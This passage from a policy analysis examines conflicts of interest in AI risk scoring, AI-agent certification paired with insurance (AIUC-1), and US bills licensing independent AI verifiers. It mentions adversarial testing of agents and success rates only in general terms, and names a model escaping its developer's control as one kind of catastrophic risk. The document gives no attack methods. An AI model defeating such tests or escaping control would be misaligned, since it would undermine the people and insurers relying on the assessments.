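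A weaker claim has better support. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports in *Old Policies for New Technology* that some insurers make clients disclose their AI use and governance as a condition of cover. WTW had itself published a summary of interviews and other research by the law professor Anat Lior, in which underwriters ask clients whether a person can override their AI and how they prevent bias. Lior and Madhok (2025) write in *Insuring the AI Age* that good answers can improve a client's terms.

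Willis, Aon and Marsh all gain if companies fear for their renewals, because worried companies look for a broker who knows the market and for advice on governance. But Willis also handles a great many renewals, so it could settle whether insurers refuse to renew companies without documented AI governance. It could publish how many such clients came up for renewal, how many the insurer refused, and on which types of policy. Until someone publishes such a count, a buyer should not treat refusal as the likely result of a low score.

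### Marsh's Risk Companion

Marsh launched a related set of tools, Risk Companion, in April 2026. It uses AI to analyze all kinds of client risks and does not specifically assess the client's use of AI. Marsh (2026) says clients can use one part, Renewal Companion, to compare amounts of cover and retentions (the part of each loss the client pays itself) and then publish "board-ready recommendations". Marsh does not discuss its pay in the announcement.

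Risk Companion leads more directly to a purchase than Aon's diagnostic does, because its results are insurance options. Judgment affects those results mainly through the loss model. If the model's estimate of the chance of a $10 million loss doubles, a higher limit looks like better value, and a higher limit usually means a higher premium and commission. But the client can also raise the retention and see the effect, which may lead it to buy less insurance. A broker interested only in commission would have little reason to make that easy.

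### The case for using a broker

No study has yet shown bias in Aon's diagnostic or Marsh's tools, which are both less than a year old.

Aon's consultants, not its brokers, built the diagnostic. Separate teams can help, as they did at the rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied. How much the separation helps at Aon depends on whether consultants earn anything when a client buys insurance and whether brokers can use a poor score as a sales lead. Aon addresses neither point in its material on the diagnostic, although it says all staff certify each year that they understand its codes of conduct.

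Clients have some legal protection. They can sue an adviser for careless work, and UK firms must manage their conflicts of interest. But New York brokers have no general duty to recommend the best cover, and a client would find it hard to prove that an adviser was careless in giving a maturity score ten points too low.

Buyers of an enterprise-level tool are also likely to have risk managers who can question a recommendation. These managers know insurance well but may know little about AI, and their advisers may not know much more. Wilson told Snape that AI expertise varied among brokers and that some wrongly thought technology policies needed no explicit AI wording. A manager who cannot tell whether a question should count for 15 or 40 percent of the score has to trust whoever set the weight.

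The best argument for a broker's assessment is that a broker knows what insurers ask. An engineer could find every flaw in an estimating agent and still not know how to describe the company's controls to an underwriter. According to its *AI Risk Manager Guide*, Chubb expects many AI incidents to reach insurers as familiar claims, such as negligent advice or bodily injury, so experience with ordinary policies is also useful. A client that answers Aon's questions in July will be better prepared for its renewal in January.

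But the practices insurers favor may not prevent accidents. Lior and Madhok write that underwriters generally favor having a person involved in critical AI decisions. They add that scholars have called such a person a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame but can do little to prevent the harm. If an engineer has thirty seconds to approve each estimate, the company can truthfully report human oversight and earn a better score without preventing the error that makes the beam too light.

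Some evidence also suggests that brokers have not been overselling. Lior found that they tended to reassure clients that existing policies were enough for AI, unless a gap was obvious. This is at least as consistent with understating risk as with honest advice, since reassurance keeps a client happy and takes no work. Brokers also had few AI policies to sell at the time, so their advice could change as more insurers offer them.

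A researcher could test for bias by submitting identical questionnaire answers from several invented companies, some with a fixed-fee contract and others paying by commission, and comparing the scores and recommendations. Anagol and colleagues did something similar when they sent trained customers to insurance agents in India. Aon could run a simpler test on its own records by comparing how often fixed-fee and commission clients with similar scores went on to buy AI cover.

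### What a buyer can ask for

Before filling in the questionnaire, the construction company should ask Aon for written pay terms covering the diagnostic, any consulting that follows, and any insurance Aon arranges within, say, the next two years. Aon invites clients to ask its compliance department whether a potential insurer has a managing general agency agreement with the group. It also publishes a list of the insurers it holds shares in.

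The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Compensation disclosure form* is a useful model. Brokers who charge a client a fee and also take commission can use it to disclose both, and the broker and client both sign it. The form has a section on contingent commissions. However, brokers who earn only commission do not have to fill in the form, so their clients would need to ask.

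A client can also ask to take its own policies out of the bonus calculation. Law Insider's *Common use of Contingent Compensation Clause in Contracts* reproduces an unnamed broker's promise to ask insurers to leave a client's business out of their contingent payments if the client prefers. The broker says this would not change the client's price. Leaving the business out would still remove the broker's reason to steer that client's policies toward a bonus threshold.

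The company should ask to see the scoring questions, weights and thresholds, and ask Aon to recalculate the result with equal weights. If the top three recommendations stay the same, the choice of weights has little effect on them. If "review insurance" drops from first to fifth, its top ranking depended on Aon's weights. Aon may refuse to release its full method because rivals could copy it, but it could still rerun one client's answers.

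Finally, the company can ask a broker that wasn't involved in the assessment to quote for the same AI cover. It should share its questionnaire answers but not the score, so that the second broker forms its own view of the risk. Insurers often won't quote for one client through two brokers at once, so the company should first decide which broker approaches which insurer. It should also ask both brokers what the premium would be if an engineer checked every structural estimate.

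## AIUC-1, a certificate from a company that also arranges insurance

Aon gives its score to the client that ordered it, whereas a certificate is for outsiders deciding whether to trust a product they haven't tested. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies AI agents and also arranges insurance on the agents it has certified. Its founders argue that the insurance keeps AIUC honest when it certifies agents, because it earns less when a certified agent causes losses. Losses do reduce AIUC's earnings, but on plausible terms it could still profit from certifying an agent even when the insurers behind the policy should expect to lose money on it.

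### From the standard to the certificate

Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been Anthropic's first product hire. His cofounder Rajiv Dattani had worked on insurance as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, then became chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

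The AIUC-1 standard has 51 requirements in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society, according to Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*. Kvist and Dattani explained the process in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIUC reads the developer's policies and code to see whether the required safeguards exist, then attacks the agent to see whether they work. For example, if a developer needs a filter that checks the agent's answers against source documents, the testers try to make the agent invent something despite the filter. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the attacks every quarter.

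Kvist said that up to 25 percent of certain kinds of attack succeed in the first round. He said AIUC then helps the developer add safeguards, and the failure rate often drops by 90 percent in later rounds. A drop of that size from 25 percent would still let 2.5 percent of attacks through. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, cited research in which human attackers got past every defense they tried. Kvist replied that no system is unbreakable and that the market determines how much testing is enough, through the assurance buyers want and what people will pay for. The developer pays for the testing, so a developer in a hurry has some influence over how thoroughly AIUC tests its agent.

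In February 2026, the accounting firm Schellman became the first auditor that AIUC allowed to work on the standard (Schellman, 2026). Schellman collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC still does the testing and decides whether to certify.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with outside advice |
| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Attack the agent to test it | AIUC |
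| Collect evidence and write the report | An auditor the developer chooses, such as Schellman |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Design and price the insurance | AIUC |
| Pay the claims | Insurers |

### Customers and funding by late 2026

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced the first insurance policy based on the certificate on February 11, 2026. Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if spread evenly. ElevenLabs said the tests confirmed that the agents were robust, but it gave no failure rate. Even if all 417 attacks in a category failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.7 percent, which is more reassuring for a customer-service line than for an agent that moves money.

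Lovable, whose agents write software for people who mostly can't code, got its certificate in August. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* records that Alpharun, which makes AI tools for coaching sales staff, is also certified. In September, Neely (2026) reported in *AIUC $40m* that AIUC had raised $40 million, but didn't say whether that included the first $15 million.

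Stan writes that customers who use a certified agent "are insured, through Lloyd's of London". But according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, certification and insurance are separate products, and a developer may buy insurance after earning the certificate. Mindgard sells testing services to companies that want the certificate, so it has a financial interest in the subject but little reason to misstate this point. The contractor should therefore ask to see the policy rather than take the vendor's certificate as proof of insurance.

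### Where AIUC's income comes from

Developers pay AIUC every year for certification. Labenz guessed that prices start in the five figures and reach six, and Kvist called the range broadly correct. The price rises with the size of the product and the risk it creates. AIUC was also testing a service that certifies an agent for the way a particular customer will use it. Kvist said AI start-ups are especially willing to pay for this because it can "unlock a contract".

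Some developers need more help than others. Dattani said that AIUC's largest customer had to supply only a few hours of its engineers' time. Its smallest customer had two or three employees when they began, and AIUC worked closely with them to put the safeguards in place, then tested those safeguards itself. The help probably makes small companies' agents safer, but a tester that finds that a safeguard it recommended doesn't work also has to admit that its advice was poor.

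AIUC earns its insurance income as a managing general agent, keeping a commission on the premiums. Mindgard cites media reports that name Beazley as one of the insurers behind AIUC. Dattani said insurers would also pay AIUC according to the underwriting result, and that if losses are large, "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less". Neither he nor Kvist gave the percentages.

Schellman, the auditor, needs AIUC's permission to do this work, and it needs developers to choose it over the auditors AIUC accredits next. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor, never as a consultant, and that no conflicts of interest affect its conclusions. However, its announcement with AIUC lists "certification guidance" among its services. This may only mean explaining the process, but Schellman could easily state the limits of that guidance.

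### The critics and the founders' reply

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser objects that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He compares this to bond ratings paid for by the bond's issuer. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that the combination creates a conflict of interest at every step.

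Zeltser also objects that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which product to submit and which of its tools and data the certificate covers. A second objection is that AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas outside bodies accredit the firms that certify companies under ISO 42001. AIUC-1 is therefore a "standard" only on AIUC's own authority.

AIUC evidently knows how much the scope of an assessment matters. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives its own definition of an AI agent and lists changes that should prompt a bank to reassess one, such as a new model version, new instructions or access to a new tool. A vendor can make any of these changes the week after a quarterly test. AIUC also asked the Board to encourage outside assessment of some high-risk AI, a service AIUC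 sells, but did not ask it to require any particular certificate.

Labenz, who disclosed that he had invested in AIUC, asked the founders about the rating agencies. Kvist answered that Moody's had nothing at stake except trust, so it did not have to pay in the 2008 crisis for the risks it had helped to create, whereas AIUC would have "skin in the game" through the insurance. Stan similarly defends the certificate, writing that with insurance someone has to be willing to lose money if the controls fail.

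The insurers have most of the money at stake. AIUC's own stake is a profit-based contingent commission, like those paid to brokers, which rises when claims are low. The main defense of these commissions is that a share of the result gives a broker a reason to tell the insurer the truth. Studies haven't confirmed this, but the argument applies better to AIUC than to most brokers, because AIUC has tested the AI agent.

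The founders also point out that insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, and developed crash tests for cars. Those insurers paid for information they wanted themselves, whereas most of the money for AIUC's testing comes from the developers whose agents it tests. These precedents therefore support a different arrangement, in which Beazley and the other insurers would pay for the tests and AIUC would not sell certificates.

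### When the insurer loses and the certifier gains

An invented example shows how large the certifier's stake can be. A certifier arranged like AIUC charges a developer $100,000 a year for a certificate. The developer also buys a policy through the certifier for $200,000 a year. The certifier keeps a 15 percent commission of $30,000, which leaves $170,000. The policy has one possible claim, of $5 million. The certifier takes 20 percent of any profit left after claims, or bears 20 percent of any loss. The insurer deducts the certifier's share of a loss from its share of the profit on the other policies.

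The commission rate is realistic, but the 20 percent share is a guess. Brown & Brown's *Compensation Disclaimer* tells the broker's clients that such intermediaries may receive 15 percent of the premium on average. Optiom, a managing general agent that sells in Canada, lists commissions of 10 to 30 percent for specialty products, including those it places at Lloyd's.

If the chance of a claim is *p*, the insurer expects to keep 80 percent of $170,000 − $5,000,000 × *p*, so it breaks even when *p* is 3.4 percent. The certifier expects $100,000 + $30,000 + 20 percent of the same amount, or $164,000 − $1,000,000 × *p*, so it breaks even when *p* is 16.4 percent.

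| Yearly chance of the claim | Insurer's expected result | Certifier's expected result | Certifier's result without the certificate fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$96,000 | +$154,000 | +$54,000 |
| 3.4% | $0 | +$130,000 | +$30,000 |
| 6.4% | −$120,000 | +$100,000 | $0 |
| 10% | −$264,000 | +$64,000 | −$36,000 |
| 16.4% | −$520,000 | $0 | −$100,000 |

When a client's chance of a claim is between 3.4 and 16.4 percent, the certifier makes money on the client on average while the insurer loses money. Its stake still matters, because the certifier earns $90,000 less on a client with a 10 percent chance of a claim than on one with a 1 percent chance. It therefore prefers the safer client, but it earns more by taking the riskier one than by having no client.

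Most of the gap comes from the certificate fee. Without the fee, the certifier would stop gaining at 6.4 percent, which is still too lenient because the commission, like the fee, doesn't depend on claims. At a 30 percent commission, the insurer would break even at 2.8 percent, while the certifier would stop gaining at 18.8 percent with the fee and 8.8 percent without it.

This calculation treats the whole fee as profit. If the tests cost the certifier $60,000, it would gain only up to 10.4 percent. Developers also commit to AIUC for a year at a time, so a developer whose agent fails may already owe that year's fee. The certifier would then lose only the fees for later years by failing the agent.

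Delaware has a rule against a similar combination, according to a chart of state laws from the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators. An insurance consultant may not take a commission from an insurer when the consultant's fee "proceeds from the sale of insurance", and a broker may not take a commission once a consultant's fee has been paid. A fee for testing software probably doesn't count as a consultant's fee under the rule, but if the same principle applied to AIUC, the company would have to choose between the $100,000 and the $30,000.

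The example also fixes the premium at $200,000, but AIUC's tests are meant to let insurers charge riskier agents more. If the certifier reported a 10 percent chance of the claim, the insurer would need a premium of about $588,000 to break even, and the commission would be about $88,000. A certifier paid by commission therefore earns the most when it reports a high risk and the developer still buys the insurance, but few developers would. A developer that has to choose between paying $588,000 and having no insurance may look for another certifier, and its current certifier can keep the business by rating the agent a little safer than it is.

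### Reputation and the insurer's own checks

Kvist gave a second reason to trust AIUC, which the table leaves out. If certified agents cause large losses, insurers will stop working with it and "we'll go out of business". This could change the result. Suppose the certifier has 50 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim, and expects to earn about $7.7 million a year from them. Taking on a new client with a 10 percent chance of a claim would bring in an expected $64,000. If any claim from that client had a one-in-ten chance of making the insurer leave, and the certifier then lost a year's income, the expected loss would be $77,000, so the certifier should turn the client away.

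With only ten clients, the same calculation gives a cost of about $15,000, and the certifier should accept. So reputation restrains an established certifier more than a new one. A start-up with $40 million from investors has more to protect than this year's income, but its investors also expect it to grow, and it grows by accepting clients.

Moody's and S&P also had reputations to protect, yet they issued bad ratings. AIUC's reputation should be a stronger check in one respect, because it depends on a few insurers that see every claim and can end the arrangement, whereas bond investors were scattered and noticed the bad ratings late. Even so, an insurer can't tell much from one bad year. As with the careful broker's 50 AI policies, a claim would occur by chance in about four years out of ten, so an insurer that left after the first claim would often be leaving a good certifier.

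The insurer would learn more by checking the work itself. Contracts between insurers and managing general agents already require some supervision. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Managing General Agent Contract Checklist* lists mandatory terms that require the agent to account for every transaction and hand over the money due each month. Those terms let the insurer check the agent's bookkeeping, but not whether the agent judged a risk correctly.

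The insurer's own pricing may not expose an error either. Dattani described the results of AIUC's attacks as synthetic data that insurers can put "straight into a pricing model". That is useful because nobody has long records of AI losses. But if the attacks were too easy, the certificate and the premium would both understate the risk, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

An insurer could pay another firm to repeat the tests on a random tenth of the certified agents, as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. With 50 policies, that means five repeat tests a year. If each cost $30,000, the total would be 1.5 percent of the $10 million in premiums.

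### Harms outside the policy

A share of the underwriting result gives AIUC a reason to care about losses the policy pays for, but not about other losses. Suppose the vendor's policy covers wrong advice but excludes bodily injury. If the contractor's agent specifies too light a beam, and the beam fails and hurts someone, neither the insurer nor AIUC pays for the injury.

AIUC put requirements in the standard that its customers had not asked for. One example Kvist gave was checking whether a product would help people launch large cyberattacks, which a company buying the product might consider overkill. AIUC included such requirements because one disaster could hurt the whole industry. That counts in its favor, but its insurance income gives it little reason to test those requirements strictly. Zeltser says documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements, and he advises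 buyers to check what testing was done for them. He also advises asking for the latest quarterly results and the exact versions and tools the auditor examined.

Policy limits have the same effect. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and the policy pays at most $5 million.

| | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| Everyone affected, including the insurer | $250,000 |
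| Insurer, before the profit share | $25,000 |
| Certifier, through its 20 percent share | $5,000 |

The certifier bears 2 percent of the expected harm. It would bear the same $5,000 if the possible harm were $500 million.

A claim can also fail even when the harm is real. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that insurers sometimes find it a better investment to pay for lawyers than for safety, as in the hacking cases where lawyers discouraged written reports. AIUC's share of the result would rise by the same amount whether a safeguard prevented an accident or a lawyer defeated the victim's claim. Trout proposes that the law require more disclosure and make clearer who is liable.

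### What Trout's framework says about AIUC's market

A longer paper by the same researcher, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), examines when insurance makes people safer. It begins with the standard objection, moral hazard, which is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers more than offset this through measures such as inspecting clients, charging careful ones less, leaving clients to pay part of each loss, and refusing the riskiest.

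Trout's test has two steps. The first is to ask whether the companies were taking too little care before they were insured. They may have done so because they couldn't pay for the harm they could cause, were racing competitors, expected a government rescue, or were overconfident. If none of these applies, insurance has nothing to correct. The second step is to ask whether insurers can correct the problem, which depends on the type of client, risk and insurer, and on how the market works.

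On the first step, Trout finds the most room for improvement in catastrophes that hurt people outside the market. There is much less with small risks and accidents involving a company's own product, because customers already punish the company for those. AIUC began with smaller risks. Kvist described starting with risks of millions or tens of millions of dollars and perhaps one day reaching tens of billions. A bank that buys a voice agent can already refuse a bad one, and Kvist says banks and other large buyers ask developers many questions and sometimes don't buy. If certified agents turn out safer, pressure from buyers and the tests themselves may explain more of the improvement than the insurance does.

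The paper lists Trout with AIUC's name and an AIUC email address. A note says that AIUC did not fund the research, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. The later article adds that Trout finished the research before joining the company. The paper thanks Dattani for comments, and also Daniel Schwarcz, who has argued that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages safety. Readers should know all this, but it is little reason to discount the paper, because the main conclusions do not favour AIUC. The paper concludes that insurance will not encourage safety without government intervention, and that the best insurer for the largest risks is a mutual, a nonprofit owned by its policyholders. AIUC is a start-up with venture investors, not a mutual.

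### Late claims and very large ones

A profit share works poorly when claims arrive late, as with the contractor's beam, and growth makes late claims harder to notice. Suppose the certifier's policies bring in $2 million of premium in the first year, $4 million in the second and $8 million in the third, and that every claim arrives after two years. If the first year's policies lead to $2 million in claims, those claims use up all of that year's premium. But they arrive in the third year, when premiums are $8 million, so claims appear to be only 25 percent of premiums.

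Insurers set money aside for claims that nobody has made yet. For a new kind of risk, they have to estimate how much to set aside, and a managing general agent that tested the AI agents may supply the estimate. If AIUC published whether insurers hold back its profit share, and for how long, outsiders could judge its stake much better than they can from the phrase "skin in the game".

Very large losses are a more serious problem, because a profit share can usually fall only to zero. Dattani describes AIUC as going unpaid after large losses, which suggests that it would not owe the insurers money. If the certifier in the example were new and had ten clients, and none of the others had a claim, its share of the profit would be $340,000. A $5 million claim would reduce that share to zero, costing the certifier $340,000 instead of the $1 million assumed in the table. The certifier would then gain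 from accepting the client at any chance of a claim up to about 48 percent.

Or suppose that 20 of the agents in the larger book of 50 policies run on the same model, and a fault in it leads to 20 claims of $5 million. The insurers lose $91.5 million after using up all the book's premiums. The certifier loses the $1.7 million it would have earned, under 2 percent of the $100 million in claims. It may also go out of business, but a disaster bigger than the one needed to close it would cost it nothing more.

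AIUC takes the risk of a shared fault seriously, and urged the Financial Stability Board to track how many institutions rely on a common model. Its tests could help with this risk. But the payment gives AIUC little reason to turn away another client when many already use the same model, and the insurers would have to limit that number themselves.

Trout has evidence that insurers can handle rare disasters when they know they will pay for them. In the 1970s, insurers of US nuclear plants estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which was roughly right. The latest government report gave a figure of one in 20,000. Those insurers had little data, much as AI insurers do now. But they used their own capital, through a joint company and later also a mutual, and bore the consequences for decades. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how an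 intermediary with a fifth of the profit would behave.

For now, hardly anyone deliberately insures catastrophic AI risk. Trout reports that even OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy as much insurance as they want, and that insurers have balked at covering lawsuits far smaller than the disasters experts warn about. Kvist expects an arrangement like the one for nuclear accidents, in which the government covers losses above a cap. The insurers' incentive to be careful would then stop at the cap, though at a much higher level of losses than AIUC's does.

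### Testudo and Armilla

AIUC has two close competitors in insurance, Armilla and Testudo. Armilla is also a managing general agent. Its first product with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer covers legal costs and liabilities when AI fails, and Chaucer says it relies on Armilla's technical knowledge. Testudo took part in a ten-week start-up program at Lloyd's before it began selling cover for harm from generative AI, according to Ross (2026).

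Neither has built its insurance around a certificate that others rely on. This removes the $100,000 from the calculation, so on the example's other terms they would stop gaining once the chance of a claim reached 6.4 percent. It also changes who a lenient assessment hurts. If Armilla is too lenient, the insurer pays, but the insurer is a professional that can check Armilla's work or drop Armilla. If AIUC is too lenient, the insurer pays, and so may the contractor, who chose the agent because of the certificate and has no contract with AIUC.

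Testudo assesses much less than AIUC does. Its chief executive told Ross that it can quote a price within an hour, based on the client's business, which company's model the client uses, and what for. A contractor whose engineers check every estimate might get the same quote as one whose engineers check none, so the pricing gives careless contractors little reason to improve. Trout argues that even crude prices help, because a company that uses AI more pays more and may reconsider how it uses it. Testudo also scans US lawsuits to see where claims are coming from and helps clients reduce their exposure, which should work well for harms that people sue over.

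An insurer would learn far more about an agent's safety from AIUC's 5,835 attacks than from an hour with a form. The problem is that AIUC sells the result to the developer. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should not choose their own safety auditors, and that insurers risking their own capital would make better judges. An insurer with its own capital at risk could hire AIUC to run the same tests for a fixed fee, and keep the results whether or not the agent passed.

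Neither AIUC nor developers have much reason to propose it, because AIUC would lose the certificate income and developers would lose something they can show to customers. Competition may have the opposite effect. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges from Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports that another start-up, Harbor, announced $10 million in funding in October 2026 to deal with the risks of AI agents. If Harbor or anyone else starts selling a rival certificate, a developer that fails AIUC's tests will be able to apply for that one instead.

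## Bills and standards on who may certify AI

Anyone can start selling AI certificates without permission. AIUC, for example, wrote its own standard and accredits its own auditors. Legislators in Washington, California and Connecticut have written rules for certifiers, which they call independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under these rules, a government agency approves private bodies to check whether AI developers have reduced the risk of harm enough. Approval can keep out certifiers who are unqualified or openly biased, but a developer can still choose the most lenient approved one.

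### Where the idea came from

According to LawAI, the scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators licensed by a government. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, proposed a voluntary version. Under his proposal, *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains, developers that met a private body's standard would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation.

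Supporters argue that legislators understand the most advanced models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. Private verifiers can change their tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law. This is a good reason to let private experts do the testing, but it doesn't settle who should hire them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

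Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire an IVO. The IVO would examine only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Such an incident could happen, for example, if a model helped someone build a weapon or escaped its developer's control.

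A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs after finding that each applicant is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate testing plan. The developer would hire a licensed IVO. The bill has no rule on who pays the IVO, but presumably the developer would.

The bill would have the Under Secretary write conflict-of-interest rules later, and those rules must require IVOs to report their funding and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill is more specific about a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

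An IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not hide an unfavorable one. The developer would publish a copy, with redactions to protect interests such as trade secrets and security. Federal officials could read the full text, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that seemed too broad.

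The standard leaves a lot to judgment. A developer passes if its safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, if a model's benefits were worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the model would pass with any chance of catastrophe below 2.5 percent. An IVO that estimated 2 percent would approve it and one that estimated 3 percent would not. Nobody could show that either was wrong, and the developer would prefer to hire the first.

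The rules on losing a license, by contrast, give an IVO a reason to report the weaknesses it finds. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified fall short of the standard, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But the threat of revocation works only if someone discovers that a model fell short, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal it. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which could work like the surprise remeasurements in Gujarat. It doesn't require any, though, so an IVO might never expect one.

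Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe involving a model that a licensed IVO had assessed could sue the IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. They would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A company that lost $2 billion of property could not sue the IVO at all. Some protection is reasonable, because no small testing firm could pay for such a disaster and few would take the job if they had to. But the bill could have capped an IVO's liability at several years' fees instead of removing nearly all of it.

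### California's SB 813

The governor signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), although LawAI's essay on IVOs lists the bill among those that failed. The signed version dropped the bill's protection for developers.

Under an early version of California's SB 813, the state attorney general would have approved the certifiers. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators later removed that presumption, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom sponsored the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the July analysis *SB 813* (2026) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

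The presumption would have made a certificate valuable whether or not it was accurate. If a developer expected to pay $1 million a year in damages and the presumption cut this to $600,000, a certificate from a lenient certifier would be worth $400,000 a year, the same as one from a strict certifier.

Under the final law, California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. No company has to use one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but its pay can't depend on the result, and it can't depend on that company for its operations or management. The pay rule prevents a bonus for passing a client, but a client who fails may still hire another IVO the next year.

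In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit to a standard identified under the law is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This applies to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, so a contractor that used AI could cite such an audit after a beam fails. The clause mentions that an audit took place but not its result, so the injured person's lawyer should ask what the auditor found.

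### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows the state's Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs for a voluntary trial program from October 2027 to March 2031. Each applicant proposes its own measurements, conflict-of-interest policy and definition of acceptable risk. The act has no rule on who pays.

Connecticut limits the use of a verification in court more carefully than California does. A developer can use one as evidence only in a private lawsuit over injury or property damage, and only for the kind of harm that the IVO's program covers. For example, a developer can't use a verification of how well its model protects personal data in a case about a failed beam. It also can't use a verification if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required correction, or if the attorney general or a state agency is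 suing.

The commissioner of the department can remove an IVO if its process is ineffective or misleading, or if it isn't independent. The commissioner can also act if a verified model causes the kind of harm the program was supposed to prevent and that harm reveals a material flaw in the program.

The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. An evaluation that early would miss a failure like the one in the contractor's case, where the beam fails two years after the estimate. The evaluators could count how many developers took part, but they would learn little about whether verification prevented injuries unless they paid for repeat tests of some verified models.

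| | FRONTIER Act | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use an IVO | The largest developers | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who selects it | Developer | Assessed company | Developer |
| Who pays it | No rule | Assessed company may | No rule |
| Who approves and removes it | Under Secretary of Commerce | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection |
| What verification does in court | Nothing for the developer, but the IVO is nearly immune | Relevant, not conclusive | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
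| Conflicts barred | Lack of independence from the AI industry, with details to follow | Pay that depends on the result, dependence on the assessed company | Each IVO writes its own policy |

None of the three texts expressly bars an IVO from selling insurance on models it approves or repair work on models it doesn't approve. Federal and California regulators could add such a rule. The federal bill would stop states from imposing new outside-audit duties on developers, but the California and Connecticut programs would probably remain in place because they are voluntary.

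### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

LawAI objects that developers would usually select and pay their own IVOs, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that the insurer would risk its own money on the assessment. An insurer could charge a careless developer more or refuse to insure it, and a developer that no insurer would accept could not operate legally. At present, a developer that dislikes an insurer's terms can go without insurance.

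Another LawAI article gives a further reason to involve insurers. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors, but gains nothing from their added safety. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house that doesn't burn, so it may pay for precautions that no single owner would. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could gain from safety research that helped all of them.

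Developers could also raise the money from investors by issuing catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes. The investors' money would sit in a separate legal entity, where it would remain available even if the developer went bankrupt, and the developer would pay them a regular return. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the money would go toward the losses. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a license, much as they require cover for nuclear plants.

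Insurers and investors would still need someone to examine the models. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that even then insurers had no verification system that would let them reduce risk as well as price it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues for IVOs on the grounds that insurers can't cover catastrophic AI risk until they have outside assessments they trust.

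The two proposals could therefore be combined by having an insurer hire an IVO, pay it and decide whether to use it again. This would answer LawAI's main objection and give the insurer the information it lacks. It would not make insurers care about losses above the policy limit, so a regulator would still have to set that limit high enough.

### How IVO supporters answer

Fathom set out much of its answer before LawAI's essay appeared. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the nonprofit argues that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard should be separate. It criticizes OpenAI's proposal that developers hire their own auditors, because those auditors would not need a government license with rules on financial independence. But a developer would also hire its own IVO under the FRONTIER Act, so Fathom's answer depends almost entirely on how strict the licensing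 rules turn out to be.

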